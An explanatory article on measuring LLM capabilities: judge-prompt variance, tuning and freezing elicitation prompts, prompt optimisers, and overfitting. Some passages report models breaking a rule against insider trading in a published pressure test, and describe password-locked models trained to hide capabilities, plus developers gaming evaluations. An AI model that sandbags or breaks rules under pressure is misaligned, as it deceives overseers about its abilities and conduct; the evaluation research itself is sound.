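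The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

| Judge prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims, expert role | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Separate claims, no role | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall verdict, expert role | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall verdict, no role | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

Rewording the prompt while keeping the same structure and role changed the rate by up to 20 points. The third version gave the highest rate in every row. Zhang suggests that its description of the expert, a "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter. But the third version was also the strictest when it gave the judge no role, so something else must be at least part of the cause.

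The range is much smaller for some models and subjects. The rate for GPT-4.1 stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Averaged over the models, the range for copyright requests was 39.6 points, while no other category exceeded 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they account for roughly four fifths of the variation in the overall rate. The range for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, which is still large compared with an average harmful rate of 5.5%. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the study doesn't show which judge prompt was most accurate.

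In the safety test that Messing analysed, disagreement between judges about which items were safe was the largest component of the variance, at 43.9%. The wording of the judge prompt accounted for only about 4%.

Much of the apparent contradiction between these findings comes from the designs. Zhang's main experiment used one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it couldn't measure disagreement between judges or separate wording that makes every judge stricter from wording that affects only that judge. Messing used three judges and counted judge-specific wording effects as an interaction. In a simulation based on the safety test, that interaction was the largest part, at 46%, of the variance that a developer could exploit by trying several variants and reporting the best.

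The units also differ. The 12 rates for DeepSeek V3 have a standard deviation of about 8.8 points, and their variance is about 4% of the variance of individual verdicts. A range of 24 points and a small share of the variance can therefore describe the same data.

The replies in Messing's test were also easier to judge. About 94% were safe and most got unanimous verdicts, while many of DeepSeek V3's replies were open to dispute. Messing's five prompts were close paraphrases written by a language model, so Messing treats the estimate of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. The close paraphrasing probably explains less of the difference, since most of the change in Zhang's data also came from rewording.

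Zhang ran a supplementary experiment with three judges but gave each one different prompts. GLM-5 classified 14.2% of replies as harmful and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 7.9%, but GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two when compared on the same prompts. It received all the third versions, on which Claude averaged about 17% in the main experiment. Separating the effect of the judge from that of the prompt would require running every judge with every prompt, which Zhang proposes as future work.

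An evaluator can measure the effect of the judge prompt by regrading the saved replies, without running the tested model again. For DeepSeek V3, the item error is about 2.2 points. Treating the judge prompt as a random draw raises the standard error to about 9 points for a single prompt, and averaging over four prompts lowers it to about 5. But if all the prompts make the judge too strict, averaging won't correct that. If people have graded a sample of the replies, choosing the judge prompt that best matches their grades may help more than averaging.

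### Whether templates are random draws

The formula treats templates as a random sample, but evaluators have no list of all the templates that reasonable people might write to draw from. They make up a few or ask a language model for paraphrases, so a variance calculated from five of these may reflect their author's habits rather than how much reasonable templates vary.

Items have the same problem. MMLU's questions are not a random sample of all possible questions, yet evaluators routinely calculate error bars as if they were. This is a fair objection to accepting the usual error bar while rejecting the template term, but it doesn't justify using either.

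A better reply is that the model requires only *exchangeability*. Templates are exchangeable if, before seeing any scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect one to do better than another, so that swapping their labels would change nothing. Messing states this as a formal assumption and uses simulations to test what happens when it is violated. When some simulated prompts were up to eight times as variable as others, the predictions for new designs were within 2% of the right value on average. This result is reassuring about uneven variability, but it doesn't cover a pool that lacks a whole kind of template.

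Real pools can violate the assumption in more damaging ways. A test's original instructions are often not exchangeable with paraphrases. The models that Mizrahi and colleagues tested usually scored higher with the originals, so an interval centred on the original score would be in the wrong place, however much the spread among paraphrase scores widened it. Templates may also share a feature that affects the score, as Zhang's third versions do. Twelve such templates contain less information than 12 independent ones, so dividing the template variance by 12 makes the error bar too narrow.

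The developer can make the draw actually random by publishing a pool of templates and having a program choose from it. If the program picks ten of the 100 templates, the template term is also multiplied by 1 − 10/100, and running all 100 removes it. The resulting error bar applies only to the average over that pool, not to templates outside it or to extreme quantiles like those PromptEval estimates.

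If an evaluator has only three or four templates and chose each for a different reason, it may be more honest to treat them as fixed. The evaluator then reports a separate score for each template, with an error bar based on variation across items, and makes no claim about other templates.

A template picked for its high score isn't a random draw either, so the template term doesn't apply to it. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten variants and reports the best, and found that this inflated the score by 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. An evaluator who deliberately searches for a strong prompt also chooses it by its score, but can report its performance on held-out items and calculate the error bar from those items alone.

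## Designing and testing an elicitation prompt

An evaluator designing an elicitation prompt tunes it on some items and tests it on others. The procedure below combines published advice from AISI, METR and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, so an evaluator with a good reason can depart from the details.

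### Whose effort the prompt imitates

Before writing a prompt, the evaluator decides whose effort it should imitate. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power available to them. Knowing the subject helps them write prompts and judge the replies. The developer with the 200-item test might imitate someone who prompts well and has a week and a commercial account, but knows no more about the subject than an undergraduate.

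This choice limits what can go into the prompt. An undergraduate could tell the model to check its units, but it would take an expert to explain the step that most failed replies get wrong. If the prompt included that explanation, the score would partly measure the expert's knowledge. METR similarly allows facts that help on every task, such as the date or how the tools work, but counts it as a real failure when the model fails for lack of a hint about one particular task.

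The evaluator also needs a baseline, usually the test's own template with default settings. The Network's guide recommends checking early results against published scores, because a provider may be serving a faulty or compressed version of the model. It suggests using the handful of exploratory items for this check. That few items would reveal a badly broken model but not a ten-point drop in its score.

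### Splitting the items

The Network recommends dividing the test into three sets with no items in common. The evaluator first uses an exploratory set of 2 to 5 items to see how the model behaves, then compares versions of the prompt on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% are held out, and the evaluator doesn't look at them until the prompt is final. The Network calls reusing the tuning data for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

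The developer could have a program randomly assign 3 items to exploration, 147 to tuning and 50 to the final score. If the test contains near-duplicates, the program should put each group of them in the same set. Otherwise the developer could tune the prompt on one question and then test it on nearly the same one.

The split makes the result much less precise. On a 200-item test, the final score is based on only 40 to 60 items.

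| Items behind the final score | Standard error at a score of 58% |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.8 points |
| 50 | 7.0 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points |
| All 200, with no tuning | 3.5 points |

With 50 items, a score of 58% has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 72%.

The Network notes in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb. The number of tuning items usually matters more than their share of the test. If the developer is tuning by hand and will read only about 60 failed replies, 60 to 80 tuning items may be enough. With 60 for tuning and 137 held out, the standard error falls to about 4.2 points.

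A developer using an automatic optimiser can instead divide the items into five parts, tune the prompt on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat this until every part has been held out once. All 200 items then contribute to the result, but the developer has to run five searches, and the average score comes from five different prompts. This doesn't work for prompts tuned by hand, because a person will remember held-out items they read in earlier rounds.

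### Reading failures and repairing the prompt

The evaluator runs the baseline on the tuning set, fixes any grading errors, and reads the replies that are still marked wrong. These failures may come from a misread instruction, a formatting error, a refusal or a lack of skill.

METR offers some signs that a failure is spurious and that an evaluator should correct it. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and fix the failure, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. If a model always gives up early, for example, adding a sentence to the prompt may fix the problem. But METR would call it a real weakness if the model's estimates of how long a task will take were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low.

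METR has a separate category, "tradeoffs", for failures with an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause mistakes on others. METR lets evaluators either correct these failures wherever they appear, including in the final test, or fix them during tuning and accept any that remain.

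If evaluators testing a hazardous skill mark refusals as wrong answers, the score will measure the model's safeguards as well as its skill. Some refusals happen because the question is ambiguous, and a sentence explaining its setting removes them. Others come from the model's safety training. METR treats these as spurious too, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. A developer testing its own model can often use a version without that training. The Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and how they tried to get past them.

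The evaluator then tries techniques that may improve the answers themselves: worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step, and a higher reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering). AISI tells its researchers to try every prompting technique that could help. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to see what worked. Here is an invented log for the developer's test.

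| Version | Change | Reason for the change | Right out of 147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test's own template | Baseline | 76 |
| 1 | States the unit for numerical answers | Nine answers in the wrong unit | 84 |
| 2 | Explains the setting | Five refusals | 87 |
| 3 | Adds three worked examples | Replies skipped a step | 89 |
| 4 | Asks for reasoning before the answer | Slips in arithmetic | 96 |
| 5 | Raises the reasoning effort | Weak answers to long problems | 98 |
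| 6 | Adds 14 tips based on failed items | Remaining failures | 103 |

The worked examples are the three exploratory items, so they reveal nothing about the other two sets. Version 6 has the highest score, but it is also the most likely to have overfit its tuning data. According to *TextReg* (2026), a paper on preventing this problem, overfitted prompts often grow longer and collect narrow instructions that apply to only a few items. The developer should delete any tip from version 6 that wouldn't help on a new question. If few tips remain, version 5 is the better choice.

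### Freezing the prompt and scoring it once

The developer now freezes version 5, along with the model version, settings and grading rule, and runs both version 5 and the baseline on the 50 held-out items. Suppose the baseline gets 27 right (54%) and version 5 gets 31 (62%). Version 5's gain over the baseline is then 8 percentage points, down from 15 on the tuning items.

This may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the prompt suits the tuning items better than new ones. It may also be luck. If version 5 gained 8 items and lost 4, the standard error of the improvement is √12 / 50, or about 7 points, so the test can't distinguish a true gain of 8 points from one of 15.

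If the developer sees the 62%, edits the prompt and runs the held-out items again, those items have become tuning items. The developer can run each item several times to reduce random variation, but should choose the number of runs in advance.

In the final test, METR lets evaluators correct only spurious failures. They may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. If three of version 5's 19 failures were refusals, counting them as successes would raise the score from 62% to 68%.

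The corrected score no longer describes the frozen prompt, but it may be closer to what an attacker could achieve, since attackers will retry after a refusal. Rerunning the three items gives better evidence than counting them as successes, because the model might have answered them wrongly even if it hadn't refused. The developer can report both the frozen score and the corrected one.

METR's correction gives the evaluator a lot of discretion, so METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts. The reviewer checks that each remaining failure has a written explanation and could not have been easily fixed. METR's *Resources* gives a hopeful estimate that a small team with experience in such evaluations could do this within a month.

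### Letting an optimiser search

A person designing a prompt reads the failures, works out the cause and tests a few versions, while an automatic optimiser tests many more and relies mainly on their scores. One widely available optimiser is MIPROv2, part of DSPy, an open-source library for building programs from calls to language models. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original MIPRO.

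Suppose the developer gives MIPROv2 the baseline template, the grading rule and the 147 tuning items, split into 60 for training and 87 for validation. The search has three steps.

1. MIPROv2 runs the model on random training items and keeps the replies that the grading rule marks right. These become worked examples, complete with the model's reasoning. MIPROv2 combines them into several sets. By default, each set has up to four of them and up to four plain questions with their answers.
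2. A language model writes several candidate instructions. To help it, MIPROv2 supplies a summary of the training items, a summary of the program's code, some worked examples and a random tip such as "be concise".
3. MIPROv2 looks for the best combination of an instruction and a set of examples. Each trial tests one combination on 35 random validation items. A statistical model then estimates which instructions and examples tend to go with high scores, and MIPROv2 uses this to choose the next combination. After every five trials, it runs the combination with the best average on all 87 validation items. At the end it returns the one with the highest full score.

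Six instructions and six sets of examples give 36 combinations, and testing each one on all 87 validation items would take 3,132 runs. Twenty trials on 35 items each, plus four evaluations on all 87 items, take only 1,048. A score on 35 items has a standard error of more than 8 points, but the statistical model can average over all the trials that used the same instruction or the same examples.

MIPROv2 writes all its instructions before the search in step 3 begins, so it can't respond to a failure that none of the candidates addresses. Reflective optimisers can, because they show the failed replies to a language model that then rewrites the prompt. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that their optimisers had trouble inferring the rules of a complex task unless a person had written them into the starting prompt.

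In one of their experiments, the prompt for identifying iris species from measurements accidentally misspelled "versicolor" as "versicolour". A simple search over worked examples scored 94.1% on the test items with the correct spelling but only 58.7% with the misspelling. The full MIPRO method scored 68.7% with the misspelling. A third of the flowers in the dataset are versicolor, so the model was probably copying the misspelled name and being marked wrong. A person who read ten of the failed replies would have noticed the error.

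For two harder tasks, the researchers took the worked examples from GPT-4o, which is stronger than the model they were testing. In a safety test, this makes sense only if an attacker would also have access to a stronger model.

Optimisers also need plenty of items. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran MIPROv2 on six models and seven benchmarks. They took worked examples from training items, compared prompts on separate validation items, and kept the test items away from the optimiser. They give 200 examples as the intended minimum for MIPROv2, but had only 70 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On that benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the optimised prompt and 64.7% with the standard one. No other model lost more than a point, so the shortage of items is probably only part of the reason. The developer's 147 tuning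 items are also below the minimum, which is a reason to tune by hand first.

### How the procedure goes wrong

Some overfitting happens even if nobody writes a narrow instruction. Suppose the developer tries 20 equally good prompts, and each gets 30 of the 147 tuning items right or wrong at random. The highest-scoring prompt will appear about 3.5 points better than it really is. This advantage disappears on the held-out items.

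*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a loss of about this size. Across 17 optimised prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the tuning items, which guided the search, and 5.2 points on the test items. Twelve prompts improved accuracy on the tuning items, but three of those did not improve it on the test items. Copying from the tuning items explains little of the loss, because 16 of the 19 prompts in the study contained no text from them. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the gain was also smaller on 500 new tasks than on the 24 validation tasks, which the researchers attribute to selection from a small sample with a noisy judge.

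A drop from the tuning score to the held-out score can be misleading because one set of items may be harder than the other. The baseline therefore has to run on both sets, as the results from Opsahl-Ong and colleagues show.

| Task | Baseline, tuning items | Baseline, test items | MIPRO, tuning items | MIPRO, test items | Gain, tuning items | Gain, test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 30.2 | 25.3 | 44.7 | 39.0 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
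| ScoNe (logic with negation) | 57.0 | 69.1 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 17.6 | 10.3 |

Comparing an optimised prompt's gain over the baseline on the tuning and test items can reveal overfitting that its scores alone would hide. On ScoNe, the optimised prompt scores higher on the test items than on the tuning items, but its gain is 7.3 points smaller, which indicates overfitting. On HoVer, it scores 5.7 points lower on the test items, but the baseline drops by almost as much, so the test items are harder and nearly all of the gain is real.

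Tuned prompts don't always overfit. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) tuned prompts on 150 hospital notes, scored them once on 150 others, and found almost no difference in scores between the two sets. But the scores measured how often different prompts produced the same result, which doesn't show that the result was correct.

Held-out items from the same test also can't reveal every kind of overfitting. *TextReg* points out that a prompt may do well on new items from the same source but badly on harder or slightly different tasks. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a skill, not just one test, needs some items from other sources.

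In a test for a dangerous capability, overfitting can make the model look less capable than it is. If the tuning score is much higher than the final score, METR suggests also testing a version with less tuning. If that version scores higher on the held-out items, the extra tuning lowered the final score.

A comparison between models is unfair if the evaluator puts more effort into one model's prompt than another's. The evaluator may have tried 30 versions of the prompt for one model and three for another, or started both searches from a prompt tuned for the first model. A quick check is to run each model on the tuning items with the other model's prompt. If a model does better with the other's prompt than with its own, the search for its own prompt stopped too early.

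When someone repeats a test and gets a different score because of undocumented choices, the final prompt is not enough to explain the difference. The Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results, including for settings they discarded. AISI has its researchers report negative results, which also saves colleagues from repeating failed experiments.

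Stopping when the result is convenient is harder to detect. A developer hoping for a low score might stop as soon as the obvious bugs are gone. The final score would still be a valid measurement of that prompt, so its error bar would not reveal the problem. The log might reveal it if the last few versions were still gaining several points each, or if the search ended just below the threshold.

A stopping rule written in advance makes this harder. Under METR's rule, the evaluator has to fix every spurious failure seen during tuning. They can then stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. The rule could go into a preregistration, and *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) offers a protocol for writing one.

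METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to beat that result, which is a much stronger check because it doesn't depend on the first team's honesty or imagination. METR warns that if decisions to exclude or rerun tasks significantly lower the score, that is evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

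### Adopting one prompt as the standard

Once an elicitation prompt exists, other evaluators can adopt it as the canonical prompt for the test. They can then repeat the test exactly without designing a prompt themselves, and their scores share a common standard. However, a prompt tuned for one model may work badly for others.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models and tested it on the other ten, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. On those other models, the prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less. A few did worse on GPT-4.1 than the starting prompt.

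A prompt that greatly improves one model's performance can make others worse. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compares prompts for solving chess puzzles. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. A prompt designed for another model, Jev 1.13, improved all seven. Evaluators choosing a canonical prompt should test the candidates on several models, and the prompt they choose may not be the best for any single model.

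Even a prompt that helps a new model can give a misleading comparison. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompting method tuned on Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%, but Flash scored 91% with the same method. An evaluator who used this method for both models would conclude that the smaller one was better at the task, although nobody had tuned a prompt for Pro. A developer who tests a new model only with its predecessor's prompt can be misled in the same way.

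A published prompt can also end up in the training data of later models. Researchers posting on an AI safety forum looked for signs of this in a well-known behavioural test by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. The test puts a model under pressure and gives it the chance to trade on inside information, which it should refuse. The forum researchers wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length ranges, and ran every variant and the original 100 times per model.

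Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the rule. Llama 3 broke it in more than 85% of runs with the exact published prompt but in 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke it in about 30% of runs with slightly shorter versions and in none with much shorter ones. The researchers suggest that publishing the prompt created a blind spot around its wording.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The rates also rose for new paraphrases of about the same length as the original, so length may matter more than familiarity. Much shorter versions may put less pressure on the model, even if they describe the same situation. The study used a single scenario and did not show that the prompt was in either model's training data. The published scenario included a marker to help developers filter it out. The researchers admit that training a model to avoid this scenario should have made violations less common, and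 that they can't explain why the opposite happened. A comparison with an unpublished scenario of similar length and structure would help separate the effects of familiarity and length.

The results still show that one canonical prompt can badly misrepresent a model's behaviour, whatever the cause. Evaluators who rely on a single prompt can keep a few paraphrases private and run them alongside it. If the gap between the canonical prompt's score and the paraphrases' scores widens for a new model, the canonical prompt may no longer be a good standard for the test.

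## What designed prompts gain and what they leave hidden

Designed prompts usually raise scores by a few percentage points over ordinary templates in published comparisons, which mostly use short questions with definite answers. Much of that gain can come from simply asking the model to reason before answering. A model may also have capabilities that neither kind of prompt brings out, and researchers look for these by training the model a little further.

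### Five prompting methods on seven benchmarks

Aali and colleagues tested six models on HELM's versions of three general benchmarks and four medical ones. The general ones were MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On each benchmark, every model received five prompts:

1. HELM's own prompt, with no solved examples and no request for reasoning.
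2. The same instruction in the layout that the DSPy library uses.
3. That layout with a request to reason step by step.
4. Reasoning plus up to three worked examples, which a random search selected.
5. Reasoning plus an instruction and up to three examples, which MIPROv2 selected.

The table gives each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | HELM's prompt | New layout | Reasoning | Random search | MIPROv2 |
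|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

Accuracy was 6 points higher on average with each model's best prompt than with HELM's prompt. Nearly all of this gain came from asking models to reason. The new layout alone raised the average over all models from 60.5% to 61.4%, and adding the request for reasoning raised it to 66.2%. The two optimisers' prompts averaged 66.3% but added over 1,700 tokens per question, compared with 164 for the simple reasoning prompt.

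The 6-point figure is based on the highest of each model's five test scores, which favours prompts that happened to do well on the test items. This hardly affects the overall average, because using the random-search prompts for every model would have gained almost as much. The effect is larger on a single benchmark such as GPQA, which has 446 questions. There, the models' best scores average 59.1%, while no single method averages more than 57.6%. Some of that difference may be real, since different methods may suit different models, but some is probably luck.

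When Aali and colleagues compared the models using each model's best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The clearest case is GSM8K, where GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash under HELM's prompt (81.1% to 84.0%) but led it under the best prompts (90.7% to 84.2%). On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by less than a point under HELM's prompt and trailed it by about two under the best prompts. Both gaps are smaller than the error bars of roughly three points, so this reversal may be chance. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patient notes, o3-mini led Claude by 13 points under HELM's prompt and trailed it by 0.6 under the best prompts. Claude's final lead is too small to interpret, but the drop in o3-mini's lead is large enough to be meaningful.

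The developer of o3-mini had already trained it to reason before answering, and prompting it to do so didn't help. o3-mini's highest average came from HELM's plain instruction in the new layout. Newer reasoning models will probably gain less from this technique than the overall average suggests.

Asking for reasoning may also make the rest of the prompt matter less. On MedCalc-Bench, the researchers compared three prompts that didn't ask for reasoning with matching prompts that did. For Qwen3 4B, the mean score rose from 8.7% to 21.7% and the standard deviation between prompts fell from 3.5 to 1.0 points. For GPT-4o, the mean rose from 19.9% to 26.8% and the standard deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.2 points. Three prompts are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but if the pattern holds more widely, some of the spread between ordinary templates would disappear once every template asked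 for reasoning.

The optimisers did better on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows detailed instructions. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the plain layout, 75.3% with reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2. The researchers ran each optimiser only once, so we can't tell from the study how much another search would have found. They also limited replies to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning on a hard problem.

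### Optimising before comparing models

A company choosing a model will usually tune its prompt before deploying it. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether ranking models under one fixed prompt would lead the company to choose the right one. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public benchmarks and five in-house tasks from the software company SAP. They used GPT-4o to revise the instructions for each model and kept a change only if it raised the score on a validation set.

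They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of models, the researchers check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Over the eight tasks, $\tau$ averaged 0.23. With five models there are ten pairs, so about six kept their order and four reversed. When the researchers also optimised the worked examples, on the three public benchmarks, $\tau$ averaged 0.36.

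These low values of $\tau$ exaggerate how much a buyer would lose by skipping the optimisation. On OpenbookQA, a set of simple science questions, four of the five models scored between 95.0% and 97.4% with the original prompt, and all five scored between 94.8% and 97.2% with the optimised one. The standard error of each score is nearly one percentage point, so both rankings are close to arbitrary and a low $\tau$ between them means little.

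Other changes were too large to be luck, but some came from fixing the format of the replies. On GSM8K, the grading script took the last number in the reply as the answer. When one model correctly concluded that a man had 91 trees left after 10 years, the script recorded 10. The optimised prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end, so the script read it correctly. That model's score rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, but a better script would have recovered some of those points under the original prompt. Another model's score on a document-extraction task rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the example Sadjoli and colleagues give, it had returned empty fields until the new prompt gave clearer instructions on what to fill in.

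Optimisation also sometimes lowered scores. One model's score on GSM8K fell from 92.7% to 82.3% when MIPRO replaced the randomly chosen examples in its prompt. On MMLU, another optimised prompt did not make clear that the solved questions were only examples. The model answered them all again before reaching the real question, and the grading script took the first answer it found, which was for an example.

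Some of the reported gains are also uncertain. On two chatbot tasks, GPT-4o proposed the prompts and graded the replies, so a prompt could have gained points by producing the kind of reply that GPT-4o tends to rate highly. On a database task, Sadjoli and colleagues computed the final score on all 56 examples, 54 of which they had already used for training and validation, so a gain there may not carry over to new questions.

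Results on newer models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* ran six optimisers on eight models, most of them inexpensive ones from 2026, and scored the resulting prompts on 559 held-out puzzles. Every search began with a one-sentence request for the best move. Four models improved significantly under at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%, which put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, both at about 32%. The starting prompt was deliberately minimal, so a competent person's first attempt might have produced some of these gains.

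No optimiser improved GPT-5.6 Luna on average, and one that only adds worked examples cut its score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Muse Spark did not gain significantly either. Both models wrote more than a thousand tokens per move under the original prompt, while most of the others wrote about a dozen. o3-mini also reasons at length and gained little from a designed prompt. Luna and Muse Spark had plenty of room to improve, since they missed two thirds of the puzzles.

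The gains also didn't clearly carry over to playing chess. When three of the improved models played against the chess program Stockfish from standard openings, the average quality of their moves did not change significantly. A prompt can raise a test score without much effect on the broader skill the test is meant to measure.

### Placing a designed prompt among ordinary templates

A gain of 6 points is smaller than two reported spreads across ordinary templates. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points with only ten layouts, and Polo and colleagues found one of about 10 points within an MMLU subject. But gains and spreads aren't directly comparable, because a spread is measured from the worst template to the best, while a gain is measured from one baseline prompt, which could score anywhere between them.

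In the running example, the ordinary templates score 52% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows where a designed prompt would fall if it scored 6 points above a baseline.

| Baseline | Designed prompt | Ordinary templates below the designed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 54% | 69% |
| 52% | 58% | 93% |
| 56% | 62% | 99% |

With the same gain, a designed prompt may beat two thirds of ordinary templates or almost all of them. Mizrahi and colleagues found that a test's original instructions usually score above the average paraphrase, which makes the last row more plausible than the first. But they tested early models, and the share of templates beaten also depends on the standard deviation, which the studies of designed prompts don't report.

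Aali and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of layout changes and requests for reasoning within one study, because their first two prompts give the same instruction in different layouts. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, giving 42 scores. The new layout raised 26 of these and lowered 16, with an average absolute change of 2.7 points. Adding a request for reasoning then raised 34 and lowered 6, five of which belong to o3-mini. The effect of a new layout is therefore hard to predict, while asking for reasoning fairly dependably improves the scores of models that don't already reason.

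Changing the layout occasionally raised scores more than any design work did. Llama 3.3 70B went from 40.4% to 55.8% on GPQA with the new layout alone, and neither reasoning nor an optimiser added as much as another point. If the researchers had started from the new layout, they would have reported almost no gain from designed prompts on this test. Two layouts per test are too few to show where the designed prompts fall in the distribution of scores across templates, and both layouts use the same instruction wording.

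The closest study to a direct comparison is older and narrower. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used random tokens as the separator, the short string between a text and the label the model has to give it. Across nine classification tasks and eight models, a random separator had on average more than a 40% chance of beating the human-written ones, so the human-written ones were only somewhat better than a typical random string. Random search also came within 1% of methods in which a model wrote its own prompts. But a separator contains far less guidance than a full elicitation prompt, so these results provide little evidence about prompts that explain the task or ask for reasoning.

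*Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) plots what share of the prompts designed by each optimising model reached each score on a task that involves finding events in text. DeepSeek-R1's prompts reached high scores more consistently than GPT-4o's, which did so occasionally. A single optimised prompt is thus one draw from a distribution of designed prompts. The plot does not include ordinary templates, so it can't show how far their scores overlap with those of designed prompts.

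No study found so far places a full designed prompt within the distribution of ordinary templates for the same model and test. The experiment would not be complicated:

1. Randomly divide the items into a tuning set and a held-out set, and repair the grading before comparing any prompts.
2. Have several people write a pool of 100 templates without seeing the model's replies, and run all of them on the held-out items.
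3. Give several skilled people and several optimisers the tuning items and a fixed budget, and freeze one prompt from each.
4. As a control, spend the same budget testing the pool on the tuning items, and keep the best template.
5. Run the frozen prompts on the held-out items and report what share of the pool each one beats.

The control shows whether the designers did more than pick a lucky template. If their prompts did no better than the control, an evaluator could save effort by searching a pool. If their prompts scored well above every template, the 95% quantile of the pool would underestimate what a skilled user could achieve. Using several designers matters because a poor result from one designer might only reflect that person's skill.

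The developer's 200-item test is too small to detect a 6-point gain. If two prompts disagree on 20% of the items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.20 / 137), or 3.8 points, on 137 held-out items. On 1,000 items it is 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect that gain, but running 100 templates on 1,000 items takes 100,000 runs per model.

A version of this experiment that needs less compute could reuse the MMLU results from Polo and colleagues, who have already run 100 templates on 15 open models. Someone could tune prompts for those models on some of the questions, then run only the tuned prompts on the rest. The models are old, so the result would not be conclusive for current ones, but it would give a first estimate of how much higher designed prompts score than a pool of formatting variants.

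### Capabilities that the evaluator's prompts miss

Even a prompt that beats all 100 templates may leave part of a model's ability unused. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a capability as something a model can do under some reasonable prompt. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability the prompt is supposed to test. A capability is hidden from an evaluator if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator doesn't know that prompt. Failed prompts therefore can't prove that a capability is missing, since there is always another prompt to try.

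Evaluators normally don't know how much of a model's performance they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding capabilities on purpose. They trained open models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed the true level of performance, which they then tried to restore without the password by fine-tuning the models on new problems.

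For tasks with long replies, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem also tended to restore performance on others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password.

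The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the fine-tuned model outperformed it but often stayed far below its own true level, regardless of the number of examples. An evaluator could face the same problem with a model that is better at a subject than the people writing the examples.

When the researchers lacked good examples, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for correct ones. This often worked well, but the model had to get some answers right to begin with. On hard mathematics problems, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced too few correct answers to learn from.

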